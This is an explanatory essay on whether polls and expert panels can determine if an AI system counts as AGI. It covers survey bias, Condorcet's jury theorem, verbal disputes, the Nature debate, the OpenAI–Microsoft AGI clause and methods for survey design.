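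Pew's research suggests that this happens in practice. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that in a 2022 test, 12% of opt-in respondents who gave their age as under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. In the 2024 test, the trap questions also caught men more often than women, by 9 points. Small age or sex gaps in opt-in polls about AI, such as YouGov's 8-point gap between younger and older Britons, could have the same cause, though Pew's evidence is American.

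In December 2023, an opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. A month later, Pew Research Center asked the identically worded question in a probability sample, and 3% of under-30s agreed. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) identifies the opt-in poll as one by The Economist and YouGov.

The 18% who failed Pew's trap questions came from Lucid, an online marketplace for survey respondents, not from YouGov's panel or the ones behind AIMS, so it would be wrong to simply subtract 18% from a poll about AI. Insincere answers would have to be very numerous or very one-sided to move YouGov's 58% far, but they could more easily distort the 17% in AIMS who think sentient AI exists. If 10% of the AIMS sample were insincere and 60% of those said yes, as in the invented example, the share among sincere respondents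 would be about 12%, close to the 11% on Prolific. That may be a coincidence, since nobody has measured how many AIMS respondents were insincere or how many of those said yes.

Insincere respondents are hard to remove. Mercer also tried matching people to voter records, which made the results worse. People who refused to give their name and address were mostly honest respondents who valued their privacy, and some insincere ones gave details that matched a real voter. An automated screening service improved the data about as much as the trap questions did, but it flagged nearly half of the sample.

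### Which experts answer?

Researchers are less likely to take surveys for a small reward, but surveys of them have their own selection problem. In the subject line of its recruitment email, the Copenhagen team asked what we even mean by "intelligence" and whether it applies to ChatGPT, so anyone who read it knew the topic before deciding whether to take part. Heinrich sent the email to one of the academic mailing lists (*What do we even mean by 'intelligence'*, 2024), and the team also put the access code on a public web page (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, *Perspectives on Intelligence*).

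This kind of self-selection could have raised or lowered the 29%, since people annoyed by hype about chatbots and people excited by chatbots both had a reason to take part. If researchers who consider LLMs unintelligent were twice as likely to respond as those who consider them intelligent, the true share calling them intelligent would be about 45%, and if they were half as likely, it would be about 17%. Collecting more responses from the same lists would not narrow that range.

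Selection can be even stronger when organisers choose whom to invite. The Summit on Existential Security is a small event for people who work on threats to humanity's survival. Its organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent expected a 50% chance of AGI by 2033.

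A few months later, the LEAP panel's median was 2050. Its definition left out physical work, which several people at the summit expected to be the slowest to automate, but it required AI to outperform the top 10% of experts. Because the two definitions differ so much, we can't tell how much of the 17-year gap comes from who was in each group.

One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, asked them to read memos promoting some of those ideas, and then presented their answers as the views of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. The organisers replied that a focus on existential risk was fair for such an event, that attendees had soon decided by vote which memos got the most attention, and that many people had probably answered before reading the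 memos.

Much of the selection would have happened even with a fair invitation list. People who think AGI is a century away have less reason to make a career of preparing for it, and researchers who worry mainly about the present harms of AI rarely go to events about human extinction. Weighting the responses can't correct for this, because nobody knows how many "AI safety leaders" there are or what those missing from the sample believe.

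Yet even in this group of 59, nobody thought in February 2026 that AI meeting the organisers' definition of AGI was more likely than not to exist already. The earliest year anyone gave for a 50% chance was 2027. People who expect AGI soon do not necessarily think it is already here, and anyone who did might have seen less point in attending a summit to prepare for it.

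## Can expert opinion decide which level a system has reached?

Experts can settle many of the facts that a system's level depends on, such as how often it loses track of a long project. But they can't decide the level by voting unless they first agree on what the level means, and they have not agreed on what AGI means.

There is a good case for deferring to experts. Most people know AI from using one or two chatbots for everyday tasks. A specialist may have tested dozens of models, may know which benchmark questions leaked into the training data, and can often tell a staged demonstration from a result others could repeat. Patients trust radiologists to read scans for much the same reasons. A group of specialists should be even more reliable, because the others can outvote a member who is mistaken.

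### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 how much more reliable a group can be. Suppose an odd number of voters, *n*, choose between two answers, one of which is right. Each votes for the right answer with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), added up for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

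Here *k* is the number of voters who are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. So the majority is right about 65% of the time, a little more often than any one voter. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

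The same arithmetic works against a group whose members are wrong more often than right. If each of the 101 voters has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, and adding voters lowers that percentage further.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists the conditions for Condorcet's result: a choice between two options, a majority vote, and voters who are competent and independent. A vote on whether a model finished a task within an hour can meet all of these conditions, but each is hard to meet when the question is whether a system is AGI.

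The most serious problem with relying on expert opinion is that the question may have no single right answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* calls the existence of an objectively correct alternative the "main metaphysical assumption" behind such theorems. Suppose 101 experts are always right about what a system can do, but 60 use the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which the system does not meet, and 41 use Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's, which it does. They would vote 60 to 41 that the system is not AGI, although each expert is right by their own definition. Polling another thousand experts would only give a more precise estimate of how popular each definition is.

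Scales with several levels, such as the one devised by Morris and colleagues, also break the two-option rule. Suppose 40 of the 101 experts rate a system "emerging", 35 "competent" and 26 "expert". "Emerging" has the most votes, but 61 experts think the system is at least "competent", so the organiser can get either result by choosing how to count.

We can usually estimate experts' competence by checking their past answers to similar questions, but for AGI there are no agreed correct answers to check against. A vote of 61 to 40 for "yes" is about what you would expect if the system is AGI and each expert has a 60% chance of being right, or if it is not AGI and each has a 40% chance. Experts could easily be right less than half the time if many of them share a bias. Researchers who last tried a model a year ago will tend to underrate the current ones, and employees who own shares in an AI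 company have a reason to overrate them.

The experts are also not independent. They read the same benchmark reports and argue with the same few hundred people online. Suppose that half the time all 101 follow one influential evaluation, which is right 60% of the time, and otherwise they judge independently. The majority will then be right about 79% of the time, not 98%. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in a working paper also called *Jury Theorems*, argue that independence and competence are in fundamental tension. In this field, the shared training and evidence that make people competent also lead them to make the same mistakes.

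### Disagreeing about facts or about words

A vote is only worth counting if the voters disagree about the same thing. The American philosopher William James gave an example of a dispute in which people don't. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel clings to the trunk and keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. People who give different answers still agree about where the man and the squirrel are.

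The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a term means. His test is to ban the term and have the parties look for a part of the original dispute that they can state without it and still disagree about. If they find one, they disagree about more than the word, and if they can't, the dispute was probably verbal. People arguing over whether O.J. Simpson was a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about what he did with a knife, but those arguing over whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to disagree about without the word "planet".

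Todd and Agüera y Arcas gave opposite answers about whether the AI of early 2026 was AGI. If the term were banned, Todd would say that the systems were excellent at coding but poor at learning from experience over more than a week. Agüera y Arcas could accept this, since he separates generality from level of ability. They could then follow another of Chalmers's suggestions and use two labels, AGI₁ for a system that can attempt almost anything in language and AGI₂ for one that matches people at nearly everything. If both agree that the systems were AGI₁ but not AGI₂, they disagree only about which of the two "AGI" should mean.

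Other disputes remain even after the disputed term is banned. One expert may think that current models fail when a problem differs much from their training data, while another thinks they cope. These experts disagree about what the models will do, and they can test this by writing some new problems. If they mean different things by "differs much", they can ban that phrase too and try again. Most real arguments about AGI probably mix disagreements about words with disagreements about facts. In the Copenhagen survey, for example, researchers largely agreed on the criteria for intelligence but not on whether LLMs met them.

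Chalmers adds that people can agree only in words. One researcher may deny that a chatbot is AGI because it has no body, and another because it can't learn over several weeks. Putting the chatbot into a robot would answer the first objection but not the second. A unanimous "no" from an expert panel might therefore hide several incompatible ideas of what is missing.

The test can fail if the ban leaves people without the words to express a real disagreement. Someone who believes that a machine only imitates understanding may have little left to say if the ban covers "understand", "think" and "intelligent" as well as "AGI". Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English and arise only for especially primitive concepts. "AGI", a technical term from 1997, is unlikely to express such a concept, but "understanding" might.

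### Same abilities, different level

When a system is much stronger in some abilities than others, experts can easily agree about every ability and still disagree about the system's level. Suppose two experts accept the same scores for a system, given as percentiles among skilled adults, but weight the abilities differently. They could then place the system at different levels.

| Ability | Agreed score | Expert A's weight | Expert B's weight |
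|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99 | 40% | 10% |
| Writing | 70 | 30% | 20% |
| Visual navigation | 30 | 20% | 30% |
| Learning over several weeks | 10 | 10% | 40% |
| Weighted average | | 68 | 37 |

If the threshold is the 50th percentile, the system meets it for Expert A but not for Expert B. A third expert might reject averaging, as Burnell and colleagues do, and fail the system because two of its scores are below the median. A fourth might count the abilities on which the system scores above the median, find that they make up exactly half, and have to decide whether half is enough.

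Depending on the weights, the average could be anything from 10 to 99. If all four scores were between 65 and 70, the average would stay in that range whatever the weights. Experts should therefore agree most easily about systems that are about equally good at everything, but AI systems' abilities are uneven. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review, asks how a system that beats people at advanced mathematics can sometimes fail elementary school problems.

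How the tests are weighted matters less when psychologists test people, because a person who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have been having a similar argument about general intelligence, largely without referring to the research on human testing. The paper also shows that even specialists can confuse the levels. Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots of 2023 as "emerging" AGI, but the paper reports that they rated current systems as "competent" narrow AI and not as any level of AGI.

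Experts A and B may still have a substantive disagreement after they stop using the word "AGI". For example, if a company wants to know whether the system could replace its bookkeeper, the experts can investigate how much the job depends on learning over several weeks. But their findings would be about bookkeeping, and wouldn't show that abilities should be weighted the same way when judging general intelligence.

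### Do good forecasters make good judges?

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck that respected analysts disagreed so fundamentally about how the Cold War was going and what would happen next. According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, this raised the question of what the word "expert" even meant. Forecasts can at least be checked against what eventually happens.

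Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts about AI with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they said would happen in six months typically took six to 18 months.

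| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves an unsolved mathematics problem of Millennium Prize standard (median AI researcher, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
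| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The forecast in the top row comes from a survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. AI Impacts posted the results on its website, and the survey appears to be a later round of its series.

Todd scored himself along with everyone else, and different questions could have changed the ranking. For instance, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment. But the errors about what AI could do are large and mostly in the same direction. In Condorcet's terms, this is evidence that AI experts are not independent, since independent errors would have gone in both directions.

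Their record is weaker evidence of whether the same people can place a system on a scale. A forecaster who predicts a benchmark score knows what will count as correct, because the questions and marking scheme already exist. To place a system, an expert must also decide which scores matter. A researcher could have predicted every figure in the table exactly and still have had no reason to prefer Legg's definition of AGI to OpenAI's.

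The experts' slow forecasts don't show whether they also underrate the systems they already have. Someone who in December 2024 thought AI was 30 years from solving a Millennium problem may have underrated o1, or may equally have judged o1 correctly and underestimated how quickly its successors would improve. It isn't sensible to let the best forecasters decide either, because company leaders, who came closest in Todd's comparison, also have the largest financial stake in an announcement that AGI has arrived.

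A poor forecast doesn't refute an argument about definitions, either. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's progress in mathematics. Todd recalls that Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's prediction as "pure fantasy", and Marcus was badly wrong. But Marcus also co-wrote a reply to the best-known academic case that AGI already exists, and that reply needs an answer on its merits.

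### The argument in *Nature*

That case appeared in February 2026, seven months before OpenAI released Astra. In a *Nature* comment article titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it does. The four authors work in philosophy, data science, linguistics and cognitive science. One of them, Leon Bergen, is not the Bergen of the Turing-test experiments.

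Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They then remove requirements they consider unfair, according to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California. In their view, a general intelligence needn't be perfect, since no person is, and it needn't master every field, work the way a human brain does, or surpass people. "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too," Chen, the lead author, told Johnson.

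Chen and colleagues rely on accumulated evidence rather than a single decisive test, and sort that evidence into three tiers. The lowest tier includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly any human has made. They judged that the best LLMs had already reached the lower two tiers. AI's solutions to famous mathematical problems later in 2026 arguably meet part of the top tier.

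The article is more useful for deciding whether a system has general intelligence than how much it has. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the authors as accepting that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". They reply that we can still recognise clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. That is reasonable for a yes-or-no concept with clear examples at both ends. But a scale of levels needs thresholds, and if these are arbitrary, experts can only choose where to put them.

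Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus published a short reply in *Nature* and a longer version online. They object in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that Chen and colleagues redefined AGI. They say the term originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, which success on benchmarks doesn't establish. Companies can train models on the tests or on similar material, and the models may then do worse in real settings that differ only modestly from the tests.

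They also argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In a classic experiment, pigeons learned to tell whether a photograph had people in it, even if they had never seen that photograph before. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about other things. In a more recent comparison, LLMs and people often gave the same ratings to news sources, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models still gave confident verdicts.

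Some of the reply quickly became outdated. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down AI's early proofs of open problems as rapid recombination of existing techniques, and noted that some of the problems were merely obscure. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of more important problems by October 2026. Results in mathematics do less to undermine Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that models are unreliable outside curated tests, because proofs are unusually well-defined tasks.

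In *AI and the human mind*, also published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) makes a different objection. He argues that we infer intelligence from other people's behaviour because we have no other explanation for that behaviour. We do have one for how an LLM behaves, because people designed the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and we know how it does so. In his view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain.

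No designed machine could easily meet this standard, however capable it became, because its designers would always know the mechanism in Vannacci's sense. The standard also relies heavily on a general description of the mechanism. Someone can know that a model learned to predict tokens without knowing how it found a particular proof. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems but "do not understand why we were successful".

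Philosophers raised further objections in the comments on Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin pointed out that a look-up table with a stored reply for every possible input could give all the right answers without being intelligent. He therefore thinks how a system produces its answers is relevant evidence, and that considering it isn't prejudice against machines. Daniel Story noted that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but dismiss the demand for a body as too human-centred, even though controlling a body is one of the things humans do. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects to a similar shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and treats the question itself as a bigger problem than the argument.

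Chalmers's test sorts these objections fairly well. If Chen and Marcus stop using the words "AGI" and "intelligence", they will probably still disagree about how often a model fails at an unfamiliar task, and experiments can settle that. Chen and Maudlin might agree about every answer a model will ever give and every calculation behind it. In that case, either they disagree only about the word "intelligent", or the word expresses one of the primitive concepts for which the test does not work. Polling more experts would not resolve the disagreement either way.

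### The panel that was going to verify AGI

Chalmers also says that a dispute over a word can have serious practical consequences, for example when the word is in a contract. "AGI" was in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft worth billions of dollars. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the arrangement back to 2019, when OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, so somebody had to be able to say when that had happened.

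OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025, in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, that "an independent expert panel" would verify any AGI declaration by the company. TechRadar noted that OpenAI could no longer decide the matter alone.

If the panel had agreed that AGI had arrived, Microsoft and OpenAI's revenue-sharing arrangement would have ended. So would Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran through 2030. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived first.

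The announcement did not include the panel members' names, a procedure for choosing or polling them, or a definition of AGI. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* called a contractual dispute "almost inevitable", given how opaque the agreement was and how much money was at stake. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, according to The Decoder.

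A contract can, however, give a panel one question with one right answer, which a general poll of experts lacks. If the contract had still used the reported definition, the ability to generate $100 billion in profits, the panel would have needed experts in company accounts more than in neural networks. Under the charter's definition, it would have needed labour economists. With a clear definition, the panel could have been small, because five independent members who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 94% of the time.

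Nobody seems to have found out how the panel would have worked. In a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged. Two months later the companies amended their agreement. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", with a cap on the total. The announcement mentioned neither AGI nor a panel. Willison and the research firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that the AGI clause was gone. Apparently no contract required anyone to verify that AGI had been reached when Brockman welcomed the world to "the AGI era" in September.

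### The vote on "planet"

Astronomers voted on a disputed category in 2006. By then they had found several bodies beyond Neptune that resembled Pluto, and one of them, now called Eris, was about the same size. It was hard to justify calling Pluto a planet but not Eris. The International Astronomical Union, which officially names celestial bodies, took up the question at its meeting in Prague that August.

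The members voted to define a planet in our solar system as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto meets the first two conditions but shares its region with many other bodies, so it became a "dwarf planet". An earlier draft, which did not require a cleared orbit, would have kept Pluto and added Eris, the asteroid Ceres and Pluto's companion Charon, for a total of 12 planets.

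Both versions were compatible with everything astronomers knew about Pluto. The vote decided how to use a word, and Pluto's new status followed from facts that few people disputed. Condorcet's theorem hardly applies to such a vote, because the members were choosing a convention, and there was no right answer for the majority to find. They could still choose well or badly, depending on how useful the new category would be for research. Only a few hundred of the union's thousands of members voted, and some planetary scientists still reject the result.

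AI researchers could try the same approach by voting on a definition of AGI and then testing systems against it. But no organisation in AI has comparable authority over terms, so a company that disliked the definition could go on using its own. There would also be more borderline cases than the astronomers faced. Their phrase "cleared the neighbourhood" is vague, but it causes little trouble because the eight planets dominate their orbits by an enormous margin and Pluto comes nowhere near. "Most cognitive tasks" is vague too, and a system with uneven abilities may pass or fail depending on how the testers interpret it. AI systems also change quickly, unlike planets, so a verdict on one may be out of date before the testers have finished.

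### Will scientists agree by 2040?

In the autumn of 2023, Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina, asked technology experts and analysts how likely there was to be "scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI has been achieved". Of the 231 who answered its questions about AGI, 45% thought this very or somewhat likely, 49% thought it very or somewhat unlikely, and 6% didn't know.

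The even split is over whether scientists will agree by 2040 that AGI exists, and AGI could arrive without that agreement. Suppose someone sees an 80% chance of AGI by 2040 and, if it comes, a 50% chance that scientists will agree it has. Ignoring the possibility that scientists agree by mistake, that person's probability of a consensus is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so they should answer "somewhat unlikely". Someone who sees only a 40% chance of AGI by 2040, but thinks it would be obvious to everyone if it arrived, should give the same answer.

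Respondents were also predicting a consensus without knowing what would count as one. *Position: Hippocampal Explicit Memory Is the Cornerstone for AGI*, a June 2026 paper about memory in AI, already describes the view that AGI has not been achieved as the dominant opinion, and calls claims to the contrary "minority views". That may well be right, but no known poll has measured the size of the minority.

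A consensus could also form years after a system's release. In their Noema essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare the LLMs of 2023 to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. They expect that, decades later, people will recognise those LLMs as the first true examples of AGI. Scientists in 2040 might agree with them without having learned anything new about GPT-4, just because the field had adopted the permissive definition.

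## How could a survey separate beliefs about AI from the meaning of words?

A survey can ask separately what people think an AI system can do, what they think "AGI" means, and whether they think the system qualifies. The Copenhagen survey did part of this by asking researchers for their criteria and whether they considered LLM-based systems intelligent. But it asked about these systems in general and didn't specify how well a system had to meet each criterion. The questionnaire below goes further, though it is an illustration that nobody has run.

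| Order | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | These questions are about GPT-6 Astra, as OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, with web access but no other added software. Have you used it? | Yes, no, not sure |
| 2 | How well can Astra do each of these without help? (a) Write a clear report. (b) Solve an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. (c) Carry out a two-week project. (d) Get better at a job over several months. (e) Notice that someone is trying to cheat it. | 0 (not at all) to 10 (as well as the best office workers), where 5 means as well as a typical office worker; don't know |
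| 3 | Some people talk about "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. How well would an AI have to do each of these before you called it AGI? Would it need anything else? | The same scale, "not needed" or "don't know" for each ability; a box for other requirements |
| 4 | Was Astra AGI when OpenAI released it? | Yes, no, it depends, don't know |
| 5 | Out of every 100 people who take this survey, how many will answer yes to question 4? | 0 to 100 |

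Naming a system and a date stops respondents from judging different things. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, twice as many Americans thought that some AI was sentient as thought that ChatGPT was. The first question also mentions software because Astra's results can depend heavily on the software used to run it, called its harness. Many respondents will never have used Astra, so they need a "don't know" option to avoid guessing.

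The second question comes before any mention of AGI because people with strong views about whether AGI has arrived might adjust their ratings to match. It specifies which humans to compare Astra with, so respondents don't have to decide whether to use a toddler or a professor as the standard. It also asks for a rating of every ability, which avoids the ambiguity of the unticked boxes in the Copenhagen survey.

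The third question shows what each respondent means by AGI. It includes a box for other requirements because any list will leave something out. Højer and colleagues offered 13 criteria, and 35 of their 303 respondents still described other ones, including social and emotional traits, self-awareness and being alive.

The pollster can work out from respondents' earlier answers whether they should call Astra AGI. Suppose someone says that an AGI must score at least 5 on reports, puzzles and two-week projects, and gives Astra 9, 7 and 3. Her answers imply that Astra isn't AGI, because it falls short on projects. If she says that it is, she may have misread a question, or she may think that an AI needs only most of the abilities she listed. The earlier answers also separate people who say no for different reasons. One may think that Astra can't manage a long project, while another thinks it can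 but requires AGI to have emotions.

Respondents also need a way to reject the question, which some of the Copenhagen researchers wanted. Michael and colleagues let NLP researchers say that a question was ill-posed, that they knew too little to answer, or that they preferred not to say. Fewer than 20% chose one of these options on each question, and fewer than 10% did on three-quarters of the questions, so a survey can offer them without losing many usable answers, at least among specialists.

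This order may make people more inclined to say no, because they have just rated Astra's weaknesses. The pollster can measure the effect by asking a random group the verdict question first.

### Correcting for how people use a scale

Even with a stated comparison, two people who hold the same view may give different ratings, such as 8 and 5. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) proposed correcting for this with **anchoring vignettes**, which are short descriptions of imaginary cases. Respondents rate the real case and the imaginary ones on the same scale. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in their ratings of the imaginary cases show how differently they use the scale.

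King and colleagues tried this with 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico in 2002. In the raw answers, the Chinese respondents rated their say in government higher than the Mexican respondents did, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election. The respondents also rated how much say five imaginary people had, including a man who lacked clean drinking water, couldn't vote and suffered in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. After King and colleagues used these ratings to correct the answers, the Mexican respondents ranked higher than the Chinese.

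For the two-week project in question 2, the vignettes could describe two imaginary AI systems:

- **Alder** can finish a task that takes a person two hours. On anything longer than a day, it forgets its earlier decisions and a person has to take over.
- **Birch** can run a six-month project. It remembers what it decided, notices its own mistakes and needs no more help than an experienced project manager.

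Suppose Maya and Tom give these ratings:

| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 8 | 5 |
| Alder | 4 | 1 |
| Birch | 10 | 7 |

Maya appears to have a much higher opinion of Astra. A simple version of the correction places Astra on a new scale, on which Alder is 0 and Birch is 1:

corrected rating = (Astra − Alder) / (Birch − Alder)

Maya's corrected rating is (8 − 4)/(10 − 4), or 0.67, and Tom's is (5 − 1)/(7 − 1), also 0.67. They agree about where Astra stands between the two imaginary systems, and Tom just gives lower numbers. If Tom had given Alder a 3, his corrected rating would be 0.5, and he and Maya would still disagree.

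The formula assumes that each person's scale has equal steps, so going from 4 to 5 means as much as going from 8 to 9. King and colleagues also give a rule that doesn't need this assumption. It records only whether Astra is below Alder, level with Alder, between Alder and Birch, level with Birch, or above Birch. Maya and Tom both put Astra in between, but the rule can't show whether Astra is closer to Alder or to Birch.

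King and colleagues' respondents rated themselves, but vignettes also work when people rate something else. V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate democracy in the countries they know. It has used vignettes since 2015–16 because, in its words, "one coder's somewhat may be another coder's not really". The correction may matter less when experts know a scale well. De la Cerda, Leslie and colleagues used vignettes to compare how experts in different countries place political parties from left to right, and found statistically significant but small differences.

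The method assumes that respondents use the scale in the same way for real and imaginary cases. Tom would break this assumption if he took two points off Astra because he dislikes OpenAI. The method also assumes that everyone understands each description in the same way. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions with older people in eight countries in Africa and Asia, and neither held when the countries were compared. More detail can make a description clearer, but *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* warns that it can also make people judge the imaginary patient differently from themselves. That problem should be smaller when both cases are machines.

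Vignettes work best for one ability at a time. If the scale ran from "nothing like AGI" to "fully AGI", someone who thinks AGI needs a body might give both Alder and Birch a zero. The formula would then divide by zero and could not correct that person's ratings.

To help show what people mean by AGI, a pollster could describe everything an invented system can and can't do, then ask whether it is AGI. All respondents would have the same facts, so those who interpret the description the same way but answer differently must be using different definitions.

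### How many people does each definition need?

The survey can also test the effect of definitions directly by randomly assigning respondents to groups that see different definitions just before question 4. One group might read the definition in OpenAI's charter, another Legg's, and a third none.

The number of people needed depends on how small an effect the pollster wants to detect. Suppose 20% would say yes with one definition and 30% with the other. The approximate number needed in each group is

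*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when the definitions make no difference. The 0.84 sets the **power** at 80%, so a real rise of this size would be statistically significant in 80% of such surveys. The survey therefore needs 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21)/0.01, or about 290 people per version.

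Detecting a smaller effect requires far more people. A rise from 20% to 25% would require about 1,090 people per version, while the 34-point swing in the earlier invented example would require only about 30. Weighting usually makes a sample less precise, so a real poll would need somewhat more people than the formula gives.

A typical national poll of 1,100 people is almost large enough for four groups of 290, but most surveys of researchers are too small for two. If the Copenhagen survey had split its 303 people between two definitions, it would have had only about a 52% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%. Dreksler and colleagues recruited 582 AI researchers, just enough for two such groups, but split them between two question formats. Only one format asked for the probability that AI had experiences in 2024, and 265 researchers remained in that group after the team removed inconsistent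 answers.

Comparing subgroups of researchers requires even more people. Testing two definitions separately among students and senior researchers takes four groups of 290, or 1,160 people. At the 6.2% response rate in Dreksler and colleagues' survey, that would mean inviting nearly 19,000 researchers, and paying each participant $50 would cost $58,000. Finding out whether a definition affects students 10 points more than it affects senior researchers would take over 2,000 people, because the random errors in all four groups add up. Subgroups of eight or 20, like those for some fields in the Copenhagen survey, are too small to detect such a difference.

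### What can guesses about other people add?

Question 5 measures whether respondents know how common their view is. Michael and colleagues borrowed the idea from a survey of philosophers, whose organisers suspected that a field's "received wisdom" might rest on what most of its members think most members believe. Such mistakes can affect research, for example when someone drops a topic because they wrongly believe their colleagues don't value it. Dreksler and colleagues found that both researchers and the public tended to think their own group expected AI with subjective experience sooner than the group actually did, although the guesses were accurate in one of the two question formats.

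These guesses can also help find the right answer when the majority is wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who knew the capital is Harrisburg said no but expected to be in the minority. "No", the correct answer, therefore got more votes than people had predicted. Across 490 questions, choosing the answer that got more votes than predicted produced 21.3% fewer errors than choosing the majority's answer.

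The same could happen with question 2. Suppose most researchers assume that Astra can't carry out a two-week project, but a few have seen it do so and know that their colleagues haven't. Their answer could be more common than respondents predicted, and also correct. Prelec and colleagues warn that the method depends on the evidence respondents have, so it would fail if nobody had tried a long project.

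The method is much less useful for question 4. If respondents expect 25% of the group to say that Astra is AGI and 40% do, the reason may be that a definition that is easy to meet is more popular than they thought. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't make the definition right.

### Letting experts compare notes

**Structured expert elicitation** gives experts a chance to find out that they have understood a question differently, which a poll normally does not. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes one version. First, 10 to 20 experts make private estimates. For a quantity, each gives a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. They then see one another's figures under code names, discuss their reasons and evidence, and make a second private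 estimate. The organisers average the second estimates.

The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. The experts don't have to agree, and keeping the second estimates private makes it easier to disagree with a confident colleague. In an example from Hemming and colleagues, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a part of the Great Barrier Reef. Their first estimates averaged 10.16 because one expert guessed very high, while the rest guessed 0.5 or less. After the discussion, three people changed their estimates, including the one who had guessed very high, and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

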